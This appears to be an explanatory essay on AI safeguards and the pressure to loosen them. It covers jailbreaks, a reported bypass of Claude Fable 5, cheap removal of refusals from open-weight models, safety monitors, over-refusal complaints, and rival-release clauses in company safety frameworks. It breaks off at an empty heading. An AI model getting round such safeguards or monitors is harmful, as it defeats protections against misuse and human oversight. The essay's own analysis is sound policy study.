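# Releasing less restricted AI models or keeping safeguards: the arguments, and the risk an open model adds to web search

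## What restricts a model, and what makes one less restricted

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, explain laboratory methods and work through long tasks with little help. Much of this ability is dual-use, meaning it can be used as easily for harm as for good. For example, a model that finds security flaws in a program can help the owner fix them or help an intruder break in. Developers therefore fit their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) with safeguards, which include everything they do to stop misuse.

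AI developers disagree about how strong these safeguards should be. One side argues that strict safeguards drive customers to rivals and hinder people who defend computer systems, while attackers turn to models that anyone can download. The other side argues that each less restricted release enables people who misuse AI to do more. "Less restricted" covers several different products, so an argument about one may not apply to the others.

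### The layers of safeguards

Developers start by training a model both to be useful and to decline certain requests. This training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News, describes how some harmful requests still get through, while users complain that chatbots refuse innocent ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

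Developers also restrict models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, relies heavily on them. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries on some topics, and the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The classifiers catch some harmless queries because Anthropic sets them to err on the side of blocking.

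A classifier that looks at one exchange can miss a plan spread over fifty, so developers also monitor accounts over time. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's current models look for patterns of misuse across multiple requests, and that many business customers must let the company keep their data for 30 days for this purpose. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its other safeguards.

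The remaining layer controls who can use the model. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, requires identity checks and legal attestations for its most permissive cybersecurity models and restricts them to approved uses. Since September 2026, it has also required individual users to use hardware security keys.

No developer claims that any of these layers stops every jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the combination "defense in depth" and acknowledges that making a model fully proof against jailbreaks is probably impossible. Anthropic instead aims to make jailbreaks hard to find and to limit what each one unlocks. It worries most about a universal jailbreak, which opens up a whole class of harmful behavior at once. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

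Trained refusals are part of a model's weights and are copied with them. The classifiers, monitoring and access checks run on servers controlled by the developer or a company it licenses. An evaluation in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how separable these two kinds of safeguard are. It measured how often several versions of one model complied with requests for advanced and potentially dangerous security work. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose version, completed 1.5% of the requests with all its safeguards on. When OpenAI lifted the server-side guardrails, as it does for approved defenders, the figure rose only to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

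The server-side layer can still be useful, though it added little in this evaluation. OpenAI chose high-risk security requests, and Sol's own training already stops nearly all of those. The layer matters more when a user has persuaded the model not to refuse, which this evaluation did not attempt. It also affects routine defensive work, which OpenAI acknowledges the guardrails sometimes block. The evaluation measures whether a model responds, not how good the response is.

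### What "less restricted" can mean

In the mildest case, a developer changes its ordinary public product so that it refuses less. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced in March that the new version of ChatGPT's most-used model "significantly reduces unnecessary refusals". In one example, a user requests help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The previous version's reply opened with a long passage on what it could not help with, whereas the new version's reply requests the arrow's weight and speed.

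Anthropic has made a similar change in a more sensitive area. After software developers complained about Fable 5, it adjusted the safeguards so that they would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% less often on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security reports that in early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with version 5.1, and that it described the safeguards as equally robust.

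If that description is right, "less restricted" is a slightly misleading label for Fable 5.2, because a more accurate classifier lets more harmless requests through while still catching the harmful ones. But a more lenient classifier would also block fewer requests, so a drop in blocks doesn't show which change was made. To find out, one would need to know how many harmful requests now succeed, and the public has mainly Anthropic's word for that.

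A few companies sell models on the basis that they don't refuse requests. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup that advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and markets its latest model for offensive security work that other models decline. A company spokesperson told Wright that its models still will not produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

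A developer can also keep its public product as it is and make a special version for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI trained Sol further to make one such version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it released in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes it as less restricted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) instead presents Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos. In both arrangements the developer relaxes the refusals or the classifiers and relies more on access checks and monitoring. The total protection may fall less than the word "unrestricted" suggests, provided that the checks keep the wrong people out. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk,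 "whether from misuse or misalignment". Misalignment here means that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions.

Finally, a developer can publish the model's weights. A model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify is an open-weight model, or open model for short. People can use a closed model only through the servers of its developer or a licensed host. Claude is closed, while Kimi K3, a strong model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is open. According to CBS News, Moonshot says Kimi K3 is behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

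People often call open-weight models "open-source," but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, distinguishes the two. By its definition, an open-weight release provides only the weights, while a truly open-source one also provides the training data and the code. Outsiders can use this additional material to build a similar model. The distinction matters less for misuse, since the weights are enough to run and alter a model.

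Most models, open and closed, go through some safety training, Peter Garraghan of the AI security firm Mindgard told CBS News. An open model may therefore refuse many requests when first downloaded. It differs from a closed model in that its developer can do little about it after release.

### What publishing the weights changes

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, their requests never reach the developer, so the developer can't screen them with a classifier, monitor or ban an account, or ask for identification. The user avoids all three server-side layers without having to attack them. A company that hosts an open model for paying customers can add its own classifiers and monitoring, but a user who dislikes them can run the same weights elsewhere.

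A model trained to refuse certain requests still refuses them after its weights are released, but anyone who has the weights can change them to remove the refusals. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That is a little too strong for users who leave the model as it is, but close to the truth for anyone who sets out to remove the refusals, because doing so has become cheap. It used to take a senior specialist at a leading laboratory, according to Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice. Schwartz told WXXI News that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough, and that the work can take as little as a few minutes. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists thousands of versions altered in this way.

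Commercial versions appear about as quickly. On August 31, 2026, the company Abliteration launched a product built on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai had released earlier that month. Abliteration's version lacks many of the refusals that Z.ai had built into the model.

Some researchers are looking for protections that would still work after a model is published. Early work suggests that filtering material about biological weapons out of the training data can reduce how often a model gives harmful answers, WXXI News reports. Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never learned. Filtering suits narrow, specialized subjects better than cybersecurity, where the skill needed to find a flaw for an attacker is largely the same skill that makes a model a good programmer.

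Publishing an open model is also final, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model, change its safeguards and release it again. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The new classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests, which Anthropic acknowledged at the time, and the company began reducing the problem in later versions.

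So within half a year one developer withdrew a model, tightened its safeguards and then loosened them again. A closed developer that loosens safeguards too far can tighten them again, although it cannot undo what people did in the meantime. This isn't possible once the weights are published. If Moonshot discovered next month that Kimi K3 could do something dangerous that its tests had missed, it could publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to delete the old one, but everyone who had already downloaded the old one could still run it offline. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to judge correctly, before release, both what the model can do now and what people will later learn to do with it.

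Some people see this permanence as the main benefit. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and told WXXI News that he is working to keep the tool available even if hosting sites take altered models down. His complaint has some weight, because whoever can recall a model has power over the people who depend on it. In June, a single government order cut off every user of two models overnight, including those who had done nothing wrong.

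### Capable is not the same as unrestricted

Safeguards determine how much of a model's ability a misuser can reach, but not how much ability the model has. A weak model without safeguards may well be less dangerous than a strong model with them, because the weak model is limited by what it knows, while the strong one is dangerous to the extent that somebody gets past its safeguards. Anthropic relies on similar reasoning in Fable 5, which hands suspect queries to a less capable model.

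Removing restrictions doesn't make a model better at its work. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks in a controlled setting, but OpenAI had specifically trained it for that task. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. Ability also varies among models with few restrictions. Anthropic ran its Opus 5.5 model with the safeguards disabled on 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, and the model rediscovered 81.3% of them, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2.

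The Amazon report shows why the distinction matters. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The US government considered this serious enough to restrict the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, so the jailbreak had given nobody a new ability. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. It did not deny that the safeguards had failed, but it did deny that the failure made much difference, given what was already available.

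The dispute over less restricted models therefore comes down to two questions. The first is whether a developer should loosen its safeguards at all, given what its rivals release and what defenders need. The second is whether to measure the risk a looser model adds against ordinary web search, the models people can already download, or a world with neither.

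## The argument that developers must loosen restrictions or be outpaced

A developer with strict safeguards has to compete with developers that have looser ones. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without similar constraints.

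Some people in the industry conclude that developers should drop such constraints. The Singapore news outlet CNA quoted two of them in July 2026, after leading American models declined to analyze a break-in at Hugging Face and the company turned to a Chinese open model. Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue wrote that defenders everywhere "need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones". Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, said that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage, and that "this gap will only widen".

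Supporters seldom set out every step. Written in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Rivals offer models of similar ability with fewer restrictions.
2. Users leave a developer because of its restrictions.
3. Being outpaced by those rivals is worse than the misuse that loosening would allow.
4. Loosening would keep the developer from being outpaced.

The conclusion needs all four, and a premise can be true of one group of customers and false of another.

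### How close the rivals are

The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) ranks it among the most capable models anywhere, although Moonshot itself places it behind the best American models. CNA describes GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that Hugging Face used, as nearly equal to the American leaders in coding and agentic work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the best Chinese models may be within a few months of the best American ones, at least when Chinese developers use distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

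A four-month lead is valuable in this market. In one recent quarter, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models less than six months old. But if open models stay about four months behind, a general ability that a closed developer withholds today will be in a downloadable model by about April. The lag may be longer or shorter in specialized fields such as biology.

Chinese open models do have weaker restrictions. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites independent testing that found them far easier to jailbreak than American models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes two closed developers moving in opposite directions in the same week of September. Anthropic reduced how often its safeguards intervene, while OpenAI reserved the strongest cybersecurity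 abilities of its new Astra model for trusted testers and warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. The first premise therefore holds for open models, with a delay, but is doubtful for the closed developers that compete most directly with one another.

### Why users switch

Open models have gained users. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among many models, were Chinese and open-weight. On Vercel, another platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of all text traffic that month, up from 13% in April.

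These counts don't show why people chose the models, but price is a large part of the reason. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel, with less than half of the traffic. If both figures cover the same month, its customers paid on average at least about twice as much per unit of text as users of open models. Cheap, high-volume work seems to have moved to open models, while customers kept paying Anthropic for work they valued more. The Manhattan Institute also concludes that Chinese models "win today largely on price". Any company with servers can host an open model, so competition among hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing.

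Control is another reason to use Chinese open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that users can run them on their own machines and customize them, as well as pay less. A company that runs a model itself keeps its data in-house and doesn't depend on one supplier, as Anthropic's customers did when the government order cut them off in June.

The evidence on refusals comes mostly from security work. Hugging Face, for example, changed models because of a refusal. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some developers give special access to researchers who study defense, but academics who study offensive capabilities have much more trouble getting it. Anthropic evidently thought refusals were doing it some harm, since it loosened its biology and cybersecurity safeguards after complaints. But a law firm that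 wants contracts summarized will rarely see a refusal.

Anthropic is known for its restrictions, so its accounts are a rough test of this argument. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that for every $100 customers had spent a year earlier, the same group now spent about $900, even counting those who had cut back or left. Restrictions can't have been driving away many large customers.

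The first-half revenue is weak evidence about Fable 5, however, because Anthropic released the model only in June. In the third quarter, which is more relevant, Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to several unpopular models, the strength of Astra, possibly the season, and a rule that Anthropic would store its customers' data. He does not list refusals as a cause, and the competitor that gained ground was tightening its cybersecurity safeguards.

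The data rule is still a safeguard, and it is the best-documented case of a safeguard losing a developer business. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that when Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention of prompts and answers in June, it predicted that the rule would be unpopular with customers and would endanger the business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Customers objected, and OpenAI offered eligible customers zero retention.

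On November 23 Anthropic introduced an alternative that lets business customers store the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Software still scans the data for signs of sophisticated attacks and alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't read the conversations. This probably works well when a criminal has broken into a customer's account, but it works less well when the customer is the criminal, because the customer decides how to respond to the alert.

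The second premise is therefore partly true. Some safeguards drive customers away, but the clearest commercial damage came from a privacy problem. Refusals matter most to a specialized minority, and much of the growth of open models has other causes. A survey asking customers why they left would be more informative than any of these figures.

### What being outpaced would cost

People who say that falling behind is worse than misuse have different losses in mind. Some mean the loss of national leadership. Amodei cites US Vice President JD Vance, who warned in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and were using it to build up their armed forces and spy on people. Other losses are milder. Webster points out that widely used Chinese models may win China goodwill and business for its cloud companies, and the Manhattan Institute warns that several of these models write less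 secure code for some users.

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or for repression. He adds that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the army and the security services. If so, it makes little difference whether Claude refuses requests from the public, because a government can arrange a less restricted version for its own agencies.

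But such arrangements can fail. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The dispute was over what the state may do with a model, which is a separate issue from safeguards against criminals.

Others who make this argument are concerned with commercial survival. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes even if customers leave. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, or about six at the pace of the third quarter. But Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and was close to breaking even on operations.

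Anthropic has also survived delaying a release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise scathing about the company, quotes Amodei as writing that holding Mythos back from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic still went on to the largest stock market debut in history. Surviving one delay doesn't prove that a developer could survive a permanent handicap. But a more serious problem with the commercial version of the argument is that it weighs a loss to shareholders against harm to strangers. The public has no reason to prefer the harm unless something it values depends on that particular developer.

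A careful developer could influence its competitors. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", meaning that the company adopts responsible practices and competitors copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies usually then become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this idea but objects that Anthropic's progress also spurs competitors to build superintelligence faster, and that a developer can set an example from second place.

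A developer gets this kind of influence from being stricter than others, so if it drops its safeguards to keep its lead, it gives up part of what made the lead useful. At most, this version of the argument supports giving up minor safeguards that drive away many customers in order to keep the important ones.

The amount of misuse that looser restrictions would allow depends on what a less restricted model adds to the tools people already have, and none of the three versions of the argument establishes that amount.

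### Whether loosening would keep a developer ahead

A closed developer that loosened its safeguards could expect to win back some of the security and biology teams that had left over refusals. But unless it also cut its prices, it would still charge more than the hosts of open models. Moonshot, for example, offers Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Customers who want to run a model on their own machines would still have to go elsewhere.

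Loosening restrictions could even make closed models less dependable. The June shutdown followed a reported jailbreak, and weaker safeguards would give a government more occasions to intervene. Each intervention pushes customers toward models that nobody can shut down.

Access to chips probably affects how capable rival models become more than refusals do. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and wants tighter export controls and a crackdown on smuggling. Webster writes that the chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese startups to serve users while training their next models, and that publishing the weights lets other companies do the serving. So chip controls may hold Chinese models back while encouraging their developers to release them openly, and refusals by American models affect neither outcome.

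Distillation may also matter a lot, because it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. White House adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of using it to copy an American model for Kimi K3. Critics reply that distillation is a normal part of AI development, and that Anthropic is poorly placed to make the accusation after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Loosening a closed model's restrictions would not stop distillation. It might help the copiers, because the model would answer in fields where a stricter one refuses.

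So only a small part of the fourth premise is true. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CNA that cybersecurity safeguards are "creating a competitive opening" for rivals, but he would rather have developers control which users get which capabilities than simply remove the safeguards.

### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 reports circulated that US officials were considering barring American companies from using Chinese open models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. About 25 companies signed at first, and by August 3 more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Amodei replied on July 27 in a post that Anthropic published.

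The two sides agree on more than the coverage suggested. The signatories say that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. Amodei accepts all three claims, though he says competition may increase only for some uses. The signatories oppose banning open weights, and Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban. He adds that barring American businesses from using open models would not stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Both sides want targeted legal and commercial measures against improper distillation. The signatories stress that distillation is usually legitimate, while Amodei focuses on operations that he says are backed by an authoritarian state.

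The signatories and Amodei disagree about whether openness makes AI safer. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can examine open models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They also claim that wide access helps defenders. Amodei doubts both claims, but both sides accept that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them. Each side has a point about safeguards, since researchers can study an open model more freely, but the safeguards they develop work only if users choose to install them.

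The signatories and Amodei also disagree about when to act. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. For minor harms, waiting for proof is reasonable and avoids rules against dangers that never appear. For severe harms, Amodei has the better argument, because nobody can recall an open model after it has caused one.

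Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train or run models. Microsoft and Amazon can offer open models to their cloud customers without having trained them. Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from its own models, which open ones undercut. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Trump administration adviser David Sacks and others say scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, where safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Amodei concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies, "but that has never been my goal".

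His opposition to a ban supports that answer, but mandatory testing is harder to judge. If the tests measure whether safeguards survive once users can modify a model, they will be much harder for open models to pass, and a rule that applies equally to all developers could still favor closed ones. It could also be a correct response to a real difference in risk. Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the signatures either. Google and OpenAI signed even though both sell closed models and OpenAI had been warning Washington about powerful open models.

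The letter's signatories want more computing power for startups and researchers, shared training materials and evaluation tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They don't ask closed developers to drop any safeguards. In explaining why customers want open models, they cite cost, choice and control, but not refusals. OpenAI could sign the letter and keep strict safeguards on its own products. The letter supports the outpacing argument only indirectly, because closed developers will continue to face open rivals if Washington follows its recommendations.

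### Two developers, two possible games

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race among AI developers to a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The comparison is about the speed of development. It may also fit safeguards, depending on the payoffs, as an example with invented numbers shows.

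Two developers, A and B, each start with business worth 5. If only one loosens its safeguards, it takes 3 from the other. Each decision to loosen also leads to misuse, which reduces each developer's business by 2 through stricter laws and lost public trust. In the table, A's result comes first.

| | B keeps safeguards | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A loosens** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

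If developer B keeps its safeguards, developer A gets a payoff of 6 by loosening its own and 5 by keeping them. If B loosens its safeguards, A gets 1 by loosening and 0 by keeping them. A therefore does better by loosening whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers loosen and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by keeping their safeguards.

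Now change one number. A developer that loosens alone pays 4 instead of 2, because regulators, courts and worried customers can single it out.

| | B keeps safeguards | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A loosens** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best to keep its safeguards if B does, because keeping them gives it 5 and loosening gives it 4. If B loosens, A still does best to loosen too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Both developers can end up with 5 if each trusts the other to keep its safeguards, or with 1 if they don't.

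Finding out which table is closer to reality would require measuring how many customers move when a single developer changes only its safeguards, and how much a developer is harmed by being the only one with a visible failure. Anthropic's loosening in September was nearly a test of the first, but the company also cut prices and released a new model that month. In June, the government restricted one company's models over a jailbreak, although Anthropic said that other available models could produce the same result. This fits the second table and suggests that the harm from being the only one with a visible failure can be large.

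Data retention fits the first table better. Anthropic adopted this costly safeguard, but OpenAI offered zero retention. In the second table, OpenAI would have done best to match Anthropic. Developers may well face different payoffs for different safeguards.

Neither table has a row for the open-weight developer, which has in effect already loosened its restrictions and cannot reverse that. Against such a rival, a closed developer is always in the right-hand column. Loosening seems to be the better choice there because its payoff of 1 is based on winning back all 3 units of lost business. If most of those customers left because of price and only 1 unit returns, loosening leaves the closed developer with −1, and it does better to keep its safeguards. The tables also leave out the victims of misuse, whose losses could be far larger than the developers' own.

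### Agreed limits

If any developer that holds back alone would be outpaced, developers could agree to hold back together. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the 1,324 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to set up a pacing framework themselves, in a letter published by the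 New York State Assembly (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on November 30. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarizes its two principles. Developers should accept limits, which could rise over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and they should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick alongside other evaluations. They also complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and say pausing work on its strongest models in September came at a "real competitive cost".

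In an assurance game, reliable information about rivals could be enough to keep developers from loosening safeguards, and OpenAI's decision to publish its own perplexity figures is a small step toward that. It isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer gains by loosening even when it knows that the other won't. Somebody has to impose a penalty, and in the first table any penalty above 1 would make keeping safeguards the best choice. Amodei's proposal of the same day fits the prisoner's dilemma better. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he argues only law can ensure wide compliance, and that he wants mandatory audits and a regulator with the power to block dangerous releases.

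Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), thinks these plans to slow down are too weak and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check a voluntary pause. Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. If developers could not verify an agreement, they would remain as suspicious of one another as they are now.

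Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that agree to restrict their products may break it. The leading American developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbor, a legal protection that would let them cooperate on security threats. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it only if they regularly publish capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. That would give customers American alternatives to the Chinese models, but it would also increase the number of models that can't be recalled.

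These proposals mainly concern how capable models become and how fast. Only some address the safeguards on a finished product, so developers could agree on pace and still compete by refusing fewer requests. To reduce the pressure to loosen restrictions, an agreement would have to set minimum safeguards and bind open-weight developers before they publish. Amodei thinks China might join a narrow agreement on testing, because it too has an interest in preventing biological attacks. Webster writes that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that it has not yet seen an unacceptable risk in letting them publish. For now each developer decides alone, and some have written rules that allow them to weaken their safeguards when a rival releases a model without them.

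## Company rules that let safeguards fall when a rival releases without them

Several frontier developers publish safety frameworks specifying in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards it would then need. These promises matter most when keeping them means losing business. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made parts of their promises depend on what their rivals do.

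### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) covers AI abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a model Critical if the model creates an unprecedented kind of threat. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

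The exception appears under "Marginal risk", meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do. If another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

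The rival-release clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company weaken its safeguards but not abandon them. This is narrower than Fortune's (2025) report that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Fortune also noted that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. The 2025 framework loosened that rule by allowing the release of High models with safeguards and by letting OpenAI adjust how strong those safeguards are.

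OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. A Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is a real constraint if the rival runs a closed model with weak classifiers, but it requires very little if the rival has published its weights. Users can cheaply remove an open model's refusals, and there is no server-side layer, so almost any safeguard is more protective. OpenAI could drop most of its classifiers in response to a dangerous open model and still meet this condition, which would leave the judgment about overall risk as nearly the only limit on what it removes.

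A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of how other developers protect their models. OpenAI doesn't specify how much weight this gets. It promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary, but it commits to announcing a lowered requirement only when it invokes the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

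### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* raises concerns about the break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents in July and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and that OpenAI thinks it no longer fits the systems the company is building.

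The changes announced so far make OpenAI's safeguards stricter. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text. OpenAI now requires the system whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or evaluation. It adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

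On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model under its existing framework. That threshold had been theoretical until then, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026). OpenAI then made Astra harder to use for harmful cybersecurity requests.

It is still unclear whether the rival clause will remain after the rewrite. OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked it so far, and the company raised its requirements with Astra. But Astra is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave under competitive pressure, because the company had just had a very public security failure and had good reason to be strict.

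OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union and has no clause about rivals' releases. Under this framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce it sufficiently. A decision to lower safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework* would therefore still have to meet this requirement. OpenAI must also publish material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its justification, within 30 days. These rules provide some protection, but OpenAI defines what is acceptable, and its risk analysis may draw on market analyses and on what it learns from other deployed models.

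### Anthropic's change of February 2026

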